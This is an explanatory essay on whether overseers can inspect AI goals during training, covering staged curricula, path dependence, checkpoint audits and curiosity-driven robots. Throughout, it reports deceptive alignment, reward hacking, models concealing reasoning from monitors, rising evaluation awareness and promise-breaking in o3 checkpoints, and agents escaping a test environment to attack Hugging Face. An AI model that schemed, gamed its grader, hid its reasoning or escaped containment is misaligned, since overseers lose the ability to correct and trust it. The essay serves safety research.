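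An agent's own choices can also make a motive harder to change. Alexander described people who learn in a traumatic childhood that the world is unsafe and stay on guard as adults, even in safe surroundings. Yudkowsky suggested that people who expect something to hurt avoid it, and so never find out that it has stopped hurting. The same can happen to a reinforcement learner, because its actions determine what it learns from. If the mouse always heads for the corner, it may never find cheese that its trainers put elsewhere. The trainers could fix this by making the mouse explore, but exploration might not change a motive that has spread through the network.

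Older learning could instead become easier to edit. If training favours simple solutions, a motive may shrink over long training to a compact mechanism that researchers can find and change. Those who raise the worry about hardening also suggest this possibility, though they doubt that it holds for large networks. Such a mechanism could resist ordinary training and still be easy for an engineer to locate and switch off.

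Early stages don't have to be competitive, either. Designers could tell one agent what the task is and give another the means to do it, so that the second agent succeeds only by paying attention to the first. It would then learn to follow instructions before it learned to acquire things for itself, although it might not extend that obedience to people. If early motives do become hard to change, the first stage can do as much good as harm, and overseers have only a short time to find out whether the motives it produced are good.

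### A reflex is not yet a goal

An early inspection may find nothing worth calling a goal. Yudkowsky points out that a blender can be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would see a goal in a blender that, in house after house, spat out oranges, threw itself off the counter and broke into the fridge for apples. The young diamond-seeking robot, which approaches diamonds by reflex, is closer to the ordinary blender. But overseers mainly need to know what will guide the robot's plans later, and that may not develop from the reflex.

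*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, describes what might happen to early motives as a model comes to understand its training. (Deceptive alignment is close to what Carlsmith calls scheming.) A game-playing agent starts with a collection of proxies, such as going right because the gold coin is usually there. Its trainers keep moving the coin and changing the game until only a model that fully understands what they want can score well. Hubinger considers three ways for training to produce such a model:

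- Training perfects the proxies before the model understands that it is in training. The model then wants what its trainers want and gains nothing by pretending.
- Training replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what its trainers want. A duckling has a simple pointer of this kind when it follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother.
- Training turns the proxies into long-term goals. The model works out that it should please its trainers for now and pursue those goals later. Any long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour, so training no longer has a reason to change the one it has, and the goal crystallises.

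Hubinger considers perfect proxies unlikely, because a rough proxy already earns most of the reward and the model gains more by learning about the world. He finds a pointer more plausible but hard to aim, since it can fix on the wrong target, as a duckling that hatches in front of a person follows the person. He thinks long-term goals are the easiest result, because training only has to extend the model's horizon. Researchers who put the chance of such deception below 1% disagree, arguing that a slightly longer horizon would bring no benefit.

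The value of an early inspection depends on which of these happens. If training perfects the proxies, the inspection reveals a rough version of the final goal. If training replaces them with a pointer, the findings soon go out of date. If the proxies crystallise, the inspection may correctly identify the model's later goals, but in a short-term form that looks harmless.

Hubinger's account also supports a reply to the objection. If the proxies a model has when it begins to understand its training can become its permanent goals, trainers have reason to remove a bad proxy before then, even if it is only a reflex. They could also slow the curriculum and repeat their tests when the system starts to plan.

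However, planning and self-knowledge may develop at about the same time. Hubinger expects agents that act in the world to learn about their own situation quite early. OpenAI observes that models appear more situationally aware as they become more capable, and that their awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some behavioural tests.

### The end of training may decide the outcome

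Early shaping would be wasted if the last part of training determined the result regardless of what came before. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two extremes. Under high path dependence, structures that form early survive, so a test halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on much the same model, often after new structures have replaced the old ones late in training. The outcome then depends on the final objective and the learner's inductive biases, its tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In Hubinger's example, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and when researchers swap the colours, it sorts by colour and ignores shape.

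Low path dependence can be hard to notice until it is too late. A model may eventually develop general reasoning mechanisms that handle many cases efficiently and replace older, clumsier ones. Any safe behaviour that relied on the older mechanisms would then be lost, perhaps after passing every earlier inspection.

Hubinger cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers have trained copies of the language model BERT on the same data and got models that generalise very differently, and identical reinforcement learning runs can succeed or fail. But a network learning arithmetic may perform poorly for a long time and then settle on an exact method, apparently unaffected by its earlier errors. Gradient descent also tends to find the solutions that would appear most often if researchers set a network's weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the data. Hubinger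 leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

If he is right, the order of lessons matters less than how simple and fast each possible solution is. Hubinger argues that simplicity favours deception. A model that shares its trainers' goal has to contain a description of that goal, while a deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out what its trainers want as it goes along. This takes extra reasoning each time it acts. Critics answer that the deceptive model must also represent what its trainers want and connect that to its behaviour, so it may not be simpler at all. Either way, if order matters less than simplicity and speed, developers would do better to change the final objective or the learner's biases than to rearrange its lessons.

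The best reply to this objection is that trainers may be able to steer training runs even if those runs all turn out alike when left alone. In a small demonstration, a researcher trained a network to separate two categories, applying a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps and then removing it. The network drew a different boundary from one trained without the penalty, and kept it for at least 5,000 more steps. The brief penalty produced a boundary that random starting points might almost never lead to. Path dependence may also vary between training methods, in which case developers could choose a method partly for how well it preserves what a model learns early.

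### When early goals harden and when they wash out

An early goal can't both resist all later training and depend entirely on it. Suppose one mouse first learns to hoard cheese and another learns to share it, and both then go through the same long final phase. The mice will still differ at the end if early goals harden, but will end up alike if path dependence is low. Each claim could be true of a different goal, or both could be partly true of the same goal, as when hoarding fades slowly.

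The final phase might also reward hoarding. Both mice would then become hoarders, and an observer who had followed only the first would wrongly conclude that its early goal had hardened. Researchers need the second mouse for comparison to show that the early goal hardened.

Geodesic Research's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* suggests that the outcome depends on whether the reward distinguishes between the rival goals. In the model, an agent chooses action i with probability πᵢ, and training changes its preference for that action in proportion to πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where rᵢ is the action's reward and r̄ is the average reward. The preference for an action with above-average reward therefore grows faster when the reward is higher and when the agent already takes the action often.

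Suppose the mouse seeks the cheese 6% of the time, goes to the corner 4% of the time and otherwise wanders. The cheese is always in the corner, so both strategies earn a reward of 1, wandering earns 0, and the average reward is 0.1. Training pushes the mouse towards seeking cheese by 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and towards the corner by 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. Cheese-seeking's lead therefore grows with each update, even though both strategies earn the same reward.

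Unequal rewards change the result. In another version, Geodesic Research gives an agent an honest approach that succeeds on 80% of tasks and a cheating approach that always earns full reward. If cheating starts out rare enough, the agent learns to be honest first, but with enough further training it ends up cheating. Early goals can therefore become entrenched when the alternatives earn the same reward in later training, but disappear when an alternative earns more. This makes early shaping most useful for differences that don't affect the later reward, which also means they don't show up in a training score.

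Some traits spread without earning any reward themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy experiment that kept the reward fixed and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait spread when it accompanied good actions and declined when it accompanied bad ones. The diamond plan relies on a similar effect, which could equally spread an early interest in power.

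A goal that seems to have disappeared during training may only be inactive. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) studied a language model that could act as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on Bob's questions made the model settle on Bob, and its accuracy on Alice's questions fell to zero, even though both sets contained the same underlying questions. The researchers concluded that training had changed which character the model adopted, not what it knew.

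Later training may also undo a good start. In the toy model described in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied reinforcement learning makes an agent pursue reward itself, even if it rarely did so at first. According to Geodesic Research, nobody has yet seriously tested how well a good start protects a real language model during long reinforcement learning.

Researchers could test for hardening by changing only the order of training. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports a similar experiment on ability rather than goals. Researchers trained models on the same examples from two sources, varying which source came first. For one pair of sources, putting a particular one last raised the score on a target task by 7.75 percentage points compared with shuffling the examples. A test of goals would need to give both groups of models the same further training, because otherwise a difference might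 only reflect what each group learned most recently. If the groups still had different goals after that phase, and making it longer didn't bring them together, that would be evidence of hardening. If their goals converged, that would suggest low path dependence.

Trainers could also give the same correction early in some runs and late in others, then continue ordinary training for the same length of time after each correction. The early correction should work much better than the late one if the original goal hardens, while both should wear off if path dependence is low.

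In either experiment, researchers would need to reset the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, before the shared phase. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that optimisers can carry summaries of past updates, which might make an early lesson seem to last when the network itself hasn't retained it.

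## A third view: ordinary training can be inspected at every checkpoint

Trainers can save and test checkpoints during a continuous run. On the third view, early oversight therefore requires frequent checkpoints and good tests, but not a developmental curriculum.

Suppose the mouse trains in one continuous run and its trainers save a copy every hour. They put each copy in the same test mazes, with the cheese away from the corner. The first three copies mostly wander. The fourth finds the cheese about half the time, and the fifth nearly always goes to the corner. The trainers now know roughly when the habit took over. They look through the training mazes from the fifth hour and find that the cheese was almost always in the corner, so they go back to the fourth copy and vary the cheese's position.

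### Testing, rewinding and retraining

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes this routine for language models. Developers start with a pretrained model, train it to be helpful and honest, and audit it at several points during the training. They might examine its internal activity, try to provoke bad behaviour, or prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They also monitor the model after release and repeat the process if a problem appears.

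To find the cause, developers could read the training logs, search the data, or give the same test to a series of checkpoints to see when the behaviour began. In an easy case, they might find one task with a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled examples. If they retrain the model without finding the cause, they might hide the first symptom and leave the underlying problem in place. Anthropic reports that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning they found ways to score well without doing the work properly, and that adjusting the training partly fixed this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an interview in which an Anthropic employee described making training tasks harder to exploit as the company's main defence against reward hacking.

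Anthropic predicts, though not with certainty, that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model that then passes every test is very likely to be aligned. Its plan depends on both predictions, and repeating the loop weakens the second. Suppose a single test misses a badly aligned model one time in ten, and every retraining produces another badly aligned model. After 20 attempts, there is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one has passed. If six such tests failed independently, they would all miss the same model one time in a million, so a thousand attempts would carry only about a 0.1% risk of a false pass.

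Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion without these figures. It thinks many different excellent tests might keep working for thousands of rounds, while two or three tests could fail after a handful. But real tests probably don't fail independently, because a model that recognises one may well recognise the others. Anthropic also limits the plan to systems of roughly human-expert ability, since a much more capable system might evade the tests in ways no human tester had thought of.

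Good tests are much harder to obtain than checkpoints. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later examined one of its own reward-seeking models, nicknamed Hacker-Opus. Charnock and colleagues report that the company's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in the model, although the same checkpoint was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Saving more checkpoints wouldn't have helped, because the tests didn't cover the situations that would have revealed the problem.

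### What the final copy may hide

Bad traits may become harder to see as training continues, so testing only the finished model could miss them. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for scheming, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its overseers can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A model that has only just begun to scheme probably won't meet both conditions. It may misjudge when someone is watching, and it may have to work through its plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

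Later training could remove both weaknesses. Each time trainers catch and penalise the model, it learns more about what they can detect. The fuller version of *We need 3rd party training run assessments* adds three ways in which the written reasoning could become less revealing:

- A plan that the model has used many times no longer needs spelling out, and many developers penalise long answers.
- Training a model to sound harmless may also change how it words its private reasoning.
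- Developers who find alarming reasoning may train the model on nicer-looking examples, which comes close to teaching it to hide what it thinks.

Accidents can have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues report that a configuration error at Anthropic made rewards depend partly on what the model wrote in its scratchpad in 8% of training episodes.

The author sees a somewhat greater than 50% chance that scheming would be detectable partway through training but much harder to detect at the end. This forecast is about a kind of model that, according to Apollo, nobody has yet seen arise in ordinary training.

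Apollo wants outsiders to inspect training runs, and it distinguishes three levels of access. In a checkpoint evaluation, the outsiders test intermediate copies of the model. They might send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or test the copies themselves, which lets them follow up on anything odd. A data inspection covers the training examples, tasks and rewards. Unlike a checkpoint evaluation, it can show whether the model games the tasks it trains on. If it does, training has been rewarding it for this. In a process review, the developer hands over a record of what went wrong during the run and how it responded each time. The record shows how often the developer retrained and retested the model, and so how far to trust the final test result.

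Charnock and colleagues would place independent evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's. Their work would include testing intermediate checkpoints and reading the developer's own test records, looking for a worrying trait that rises and then drops sharply. The first two assessments of this kind examined the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents and the Hugging Face break-in rather than checkpoints. Outsiders have had some access to earlier checkpoints, however. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 alongside a later one, and its *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment that compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints.

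### How o3's behaviour changed during one run

The most detailed comparison of checkpoints uses OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. A model whose goal is to please the grader will behave the same as one whose goal is to do what its users or developers intend, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The mouse example had the same problem, with the corner in place of the grader's approval.

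To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what copies of the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals in which OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party liked but not how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the researchers had instead stated the preferences in a prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

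Let R be the share of a copy's programs that use double quotation marks. The measure of grader-following is

Δ = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). If the copies follow the grader, Δ is positive, and if they follow the users, it is negative. The logarithm makes it possible to compare common habits with rare ones, since a habit that already appears in 98% of programs has almost no room to rise in percentage terms.

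The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning run, all saved before any safety training. They compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law) in six pairs, using three features of coding style and both directions of preference. This required 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

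The later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems and in a scenario about keeping a promise, but results were mixed on two other main tests.

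Højmark and colleagues also used the promise scenario to test honesty. In this scenario, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. They made some copies of the model believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others believe the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
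|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The pattern was the same in a second scenario, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

An overseer who had run this test only on the early copy would have found a weak tendency and might have let training continue. The tendency became strong later in the same phase, with no designed boundary to prompt another inspection. Frequent checkpoints help overseers notice such changes. They also provide copies for tests that would ruin the model in training, such as filling it with false beliefs. However, the evidence comes from one run, mostly concerns coding, and doesn't show how much safety training later weakened the tendency. It also doesn't compare continuous training with staged training, so it can't show which would have produced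 less grader-following.

### Why early tests may be more trustworthy

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya at OpenAI studied the model's chain of thought in the same o3 run. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero, so o3 wasn't calling every test an alignment test. The researchers also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight or scoring outside the scenario the model was given. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test, even in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't explain the rise.

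The model's reasoning about evaluation also depended on the stated consequences of its score. In one scenario, the researchers told o3 that it was taking a test and that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased greatly over training. There was no such increase when they said instead that a score *below* that level would block deployment.

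Safety training made the results harder to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* makes the general point that when visible bad behaviour disappears, the model may only have become better at concealing it. In another scenario, where doing well leads to an unwelcome consequence for the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% at the late checkpoint to 54.5% at release, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

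Newer models have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice by the model. They found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Written reasoning may also be becoming a less useful check. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

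Behavioural tests are therefore probably most trustworthy early in training, before a model has learned to look for them. This supports Carlsmith's argument for testing models before they gain situational awareness. It doesn't particularly support training in designed stages, since the o3 copies that rarely mentioned tests came from the same continuous run as those that often did.

Early copies aren't always naive, either. The 2% includes only what o3 wrote down, and o3 may have noticed more tests than it mentioned. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 were already guessing what a grader would check and tailoring their work to it. The earliest copies are also the least like the finished system, but they are still a useful baseline for later results. If a model stops falsifying logs before it shows any sign of recognising the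 test, the improvement is easier to believe than if both changes happen together.

### Watching structure form inside the network

If behaviour becomes a less reliable guide, overseers may have to rely more on a model's internals. Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares this field to embryology and the study of finished networks to anatomy. He hopes researchers will learn to recognise the precursors of unsafe thinking and intervene in training before such thinking forms.

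Much of the work so far concerns abilities and knowledge. Its best-known result is about induction heads, small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If a story mentions Captain Okafor and "Captain" appears again a page later, an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Captain" and predicts "Okafor". Kendiukhov describes a study of 34 language models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at learning from the text it was given, after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This ability rose from less than 0.15 nats, a unit of information, to about 0.4 as induction heads formed. A simpler mechanism that keeps track of the previous token formed first, so researchers could in principle have watched for it as an early sign.

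Models also seem to learn facts in steps. During further pretraining on new facts, a model quickly forms a rough and unstable circuit, a set of connected parts that retrieves a fact. The circuit's layout then settles, and more training mostly makes the circuit more efficient. If goals developed in the same way, the best time to correct one might be before its layout settled. But a goal that guides behaviour across many situations may form quite differently from a fact or a copying mechanism.

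Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5 comes closer to the question of goals. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, researchers used probes to find that the model's activations differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and those that were harder. This difference grew over training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When the researchers altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model had been using that representation. But the researchers knew what to look for. Kendiukhov's larger hope is to spot dangerous thinking from its precursors, which would require recognising a goal that nobody had suspected.

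### What a continuous run makes harder

Supporters of staging can reply that a continuous run has no natural stopping point. Apollo has the impression that developers' alignment teams are already very rushed. It says that assessing training runs places little burden on developers, partly because the work can happen alongside training without delaying a release. But the model then keeps learning while inspectors study the results, and a bad goal may be much stronger by the time they report it. In a staged plan, the next phase can wait until the system passes inspection.

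Developers can pause a training run whenever they want. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August. OpenAI used the time to improve the isolation and monitoring of its training systems and to strengthen its alignment training. It paused because something had already gone wrong, whereas supporters of staging want scheduled stops even when everything looks fine. But a developer could also schedule stops in a continuous run, for example after every tenth of the planned compute, without changing the order of the lessons.

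Rewinding is also expensive, since Anthropic acknowledges that each correction might mean discarding a large part of a costly run. Staged training doesn't remove this cost, because a developer who finds a bad goal at the end of a phase may have to repeat the whole phase.

The other reply is that a continuous run mixes too many influences on a goal. Apollo distinguishes between local causes, such as one broken reward, and diffuse ones, such as a slight push towards power-seeking across hundreds of training tasks. Checkpoints work well for finding local causes, because investigators can choose two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and examine only the data used between them. To confirm a suspicion, they could return to the earlier checkpoint and train it twice, once with the suspect data and once without.

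A gradual change like the one in o3 is harder to trace, since there may be no short stretch of data that explains it and no obvious checkpoint to return to. Apollo worries that developers under pressure will be too quick to conclude that a problem has a simple local cause. Staging could help if each phase contained only a few kinds of task, because a new trait would then have fewer possible sources. But the source would be as hard to find in a phase with hundreds of tasks as in a continuous run, and a trait that began in one phase might become visible only in the next.

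Staging might also keep a system naive for longer if designers left material about AI training and testing out of the early phases. They would have to leave out more than the alignment tests themselves, because o3's awareness of those tests rose tenfold during a part of its training that included none of them.

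## What robots and agents driven by curiosity show about visible goals

Robots and game-playing agents driven by curiosity are too simple to recognise a test, a problem that made the later o3 results harder to interpret. Many also pass through stages, and some set their own goals. If overseers can see goals early in any system, they should be able to see them in these agents.

An overseer could inspect three things in a curiosity-driven agent. The drive is the formula the designer wrote to reward the agent, for example for surprising events. Self-set goals are targets that some agents choose during training, such as moving a ball to the left. The learned goal is what the trained agent actually pursues, and an overseer has to test the agent to find out what it is.

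An agent's drive, the goals it logs and what it pursues after training can all differ. Suppose the mouse in the maze earns its reward for surprise, regardless of whether it finds cheese or reaches a corner. Its log might show that it set itself the goal of reaching a certain door, but the trained mouse might head for a flickering screen next to the door.

### How a reward for curiosity produces goals

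A curious agent contains a model that predicts what will happen next. The agent acts, compares the prediction with what it then observes, and computes a reward from the comparison. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely. The model also trains on these observations, so its predictions improve and familiar events produce less reward. The agent then moves on to something else without being told to.

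The simplest curiosity reward is the prediction error itself. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use this version:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent observes at time t, aₜ is its action, and f is the model's prediction. The function φ turns the next observation into a shorter summary, which the model predicts. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the summary.

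Another kind of reward pays for learning progress, the rate at which the error is falling:

rₜ = (earlier error) − (current error)

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses a reward of this kind, which subtracts the current model's error from the error expected of its previous version.

The same agent can go to different places under the two formulas. Suppose the mouse's maze contains a screen of random noise and a door the mouse has begun to explore. Practice reduces the mouse's prediction error at the door but can't reduce it at the screen.

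| | Earlier error | Current error | Prediction-error reward now | Learning-progress reward now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Door | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A mouse rewarded for error does best by watching the screen, where it keeps getting a reward of 1.0 however long it stays. A mouse rewarded for progress does better at the door, but only for a while. If its error there falls from 0.8 and eventually settles at 0.1, it gets a total reward of 0.7 over that period and nothing on later visits. An overseer who inspects this mouse on a day when it keeps returning to the door might record a clear goal that is gone by the end of the week.

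Learning progress is harder to measure than the table suggests. Suppose a robot stops trying to grip an object, where its prediction error is 0.9, and starts an easier activity, where its error is 0.2. If it measures progress by comparing its error now with its error just before, the switch looks like progress of 0.7, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that such a robot would come to focus on switching between activities. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, avoids this by sorting the robot's experiences into regions, giving each region its own predictor, and measuring progress within each region. When a region contains too many experiences, the algorithm divides it in two.

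### Stages without a timetable

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the algorithm in the Playground Experiment. They put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with some toys. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite, but couldn't walk. Its sensors registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. At the start, it had no information about which actions affected which sensors.

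In the run described in detail, the robot began with random actions and then mostly looked around. Next it bit in all directions, and then it bashed without aiming at anything. After that it looked around one of the toys, so that the toy kept leaving and re-entering its view. It then began to bite the toy that could be bitten, and finally to bash the one that could be bashed. The designers had programmed only the drive and the basic movements, so these stages were emergent.

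Each run on the real robot took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them, and ran the experiment 200 more times in simulation. They checked for a sequence in which the robot looked around first, untargeted biting came before targeted biting, and untargeted bashing came before targeted bashing. The full sequence appeared in 34% of runs. Every run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% included a period of frequent successful bashing. In some runs the robot concentrated on bashing before biting.

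An overseer who expected every run to follow the full sequence would therefore have been wrong in about two runs out of three. Inspectors of a system with emergent stages have to watch each run and decide when a new stage has begun. Oudeyer and colleagues did this by counting peaks in the robot's activity. They could tell which toy the robot was facing because they knew where they had put the toys, and they knew which kinds of activity to count because the robot had only three.

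During the biting stage, the robot chose the action that promised the most learning progress at the next step, apart from some random actions. It didn't plan, and it had no stored description of a bitten toy to aim for, although an observer might naturally say that its goal was to bite the toy. In the detailed run, targeted biting rose, fell and rose again before the robot turned to bashing, which fits a drive for learning progress better than a lasting goal of biting. An overseer could check by offering the robot a new toy that it could learn to predict. If its goal were to bite the old toy, it would stay with that toy.

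An overseer can inspect the regions into which the robot divides its experiences. In a simpler simulation, Oudeyer and colleagues had a wheeled robot make sounds that controlled a toy. Sounds in one range of frequencies made the toy jump to the robot, sounds in a second made it stop, and sounds in a third made it move at random. The robot concentrated on the first range, where the result was easy to predict, and then on the second, where the distance to the toy depended on how the robot drove. It mostly avoided the third. The researchers read the record of the regions and found that the algorithm had first divided the robot's experiences by sound frequency, although it had no prior information that frequency mattered more than wheel speed.

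This is a success for inspection, but on a very small system, with three motor settings and one sensor reading. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that their rule for dividing regions produces many that people can't easily interpret. The record shows where the robot is learning now, but it can't show what the robot will do once it has learned everything there, or whether its curiosity would continue after the reward stopped.

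### When curiosity looks like another goal

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They removed the game score and the end-of-game signal from training, and used the score only to measure how well the agents played. Agents trained with one version of the curiosity reward scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on a larger scale discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

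Curiosity can make these agents play as if they wanted to win, or at least to stay alive, and anyone watching would probably conclude that they did. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick and earns points. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, which gives a curious agent more reward. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall. The agent has seen that wall so often that it is predictable and gives little reward, so the agent avoids losing.

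An overseer could separate the two explanations by changing what follows a loss. If each new game began with an unfamiliar arrangement of bricks, an agent that sought survival would still try to avoid losing, but a curious agent would have less reason to avoid it.

Two-player Pong more directly separates curiosity from the goal of winning. When Burda and colleagues had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles, the rallies grew longer and longer, whereas an agent playing to win would have tried to end them. Eventually the rallies lasted so long that the game software broke down, cycled randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the controls.

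Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents score well because game designers tend to put new things where they want players to go. Curiosity therefore works as a proxy for progress in many games, but fails where seeking new things doesn't lead to progress. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random. An overseer who knew the formula for the curiosity reward but not the game couldn't have predicted whether the agent would score well or badly.

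Even the formula is less readable than it looks, because it contains the summary φ. Burda and colleagues compared four versions of φ: the raw pixels, which worked badly; a fixed network with random weights, which worked surprisingly well; a network that learned to compress images; and a network that learned to guess which action the agent had taken from the views before and after it. The action-guessing network tends to represent things the agent can control and may leave out the rest. Designers can therefore change what surprises an agent by replacing φ, without altering the rest of the formula. An overseer would have to understand the network that computes φ to read the drive fully.

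Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy screen, using a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents also given a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Learning slowed drastically when the researchers added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Some agents still learned to reach the last room consistently, but only after much longer training.

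Oudeyer and colleagues describe how a robot rewarded for prediction error might keep running fast into a wall, because it can't predict exactly how it will bounce. Rewarding learning progress instead is meant to prevent this. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares such a reward with several others in environments with and without added noise, measuring how quickly the curiosity reward settles down and how much task reward the agents earn. If the new reward works, designers have corrected the drive, but they still have to find out whether an agent that already seeks out noise would stop after they changed its reward.

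### Robots that log their goals

Some curious robots do store explicit goals. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a robot that sets itself problems and practises them. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) later published a journal version under the same title. The robot repeats a short cycle:

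1. It observes the scene and chooses a goal, favouring the kinds of goal on which it has recently made progress.
2. It searches its memory for a movement that should achieve the goal, and may vary it.
3. It carries out the movement and records the outcome.
4. It scores the outcome against the goal and updates its estimate of progress.
5. It stores the result, which it can also use when it practises other goals.

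Suppose the goal is to move a ball by a displacement g and the ball moves by d. A suitable score is e^(−‖g − d‖²), which is 1 for a perfect result and approaches 0 as the result gets worse. If the robot aims to push the ball one unit to the right but pushes it one unit to the left, the two displacements are 2 units apart and the score is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. The same movement scores 1 for the goal of pushing the ball one unit to the left, so the robot can learn from an attempt that failed.

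Choosing goals by progress creates a curriculum automatically. The robot starts with goals on which it improves quickly, moves on as its improvement slows, and spends little time on those that never get easier. In the experiment, a robot with a four-jointed arm sat in front of two joysticks. One joystick controlled a smaller robot that could hit a tennis ball, and the ball's movement changed some lights and sounds. The researchers also included things the robot couldn't affect, such as two objects that moved at random, like a cat and a dog. Forestier and colleagues report that the robot progressed to increasingly complex skills, including using one tool to operate another.

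An overseer could log every goal this robot set, along with the outcome and the estimated progress. An entry like "ball, one unit right" would be readable because engineers had defined the possible goals in terms of measurements such as the ball's position. As Oudeyer and colleagues observe, people can easily monitor a system in which goals are explicit structures that the program creates, updates and deletes.

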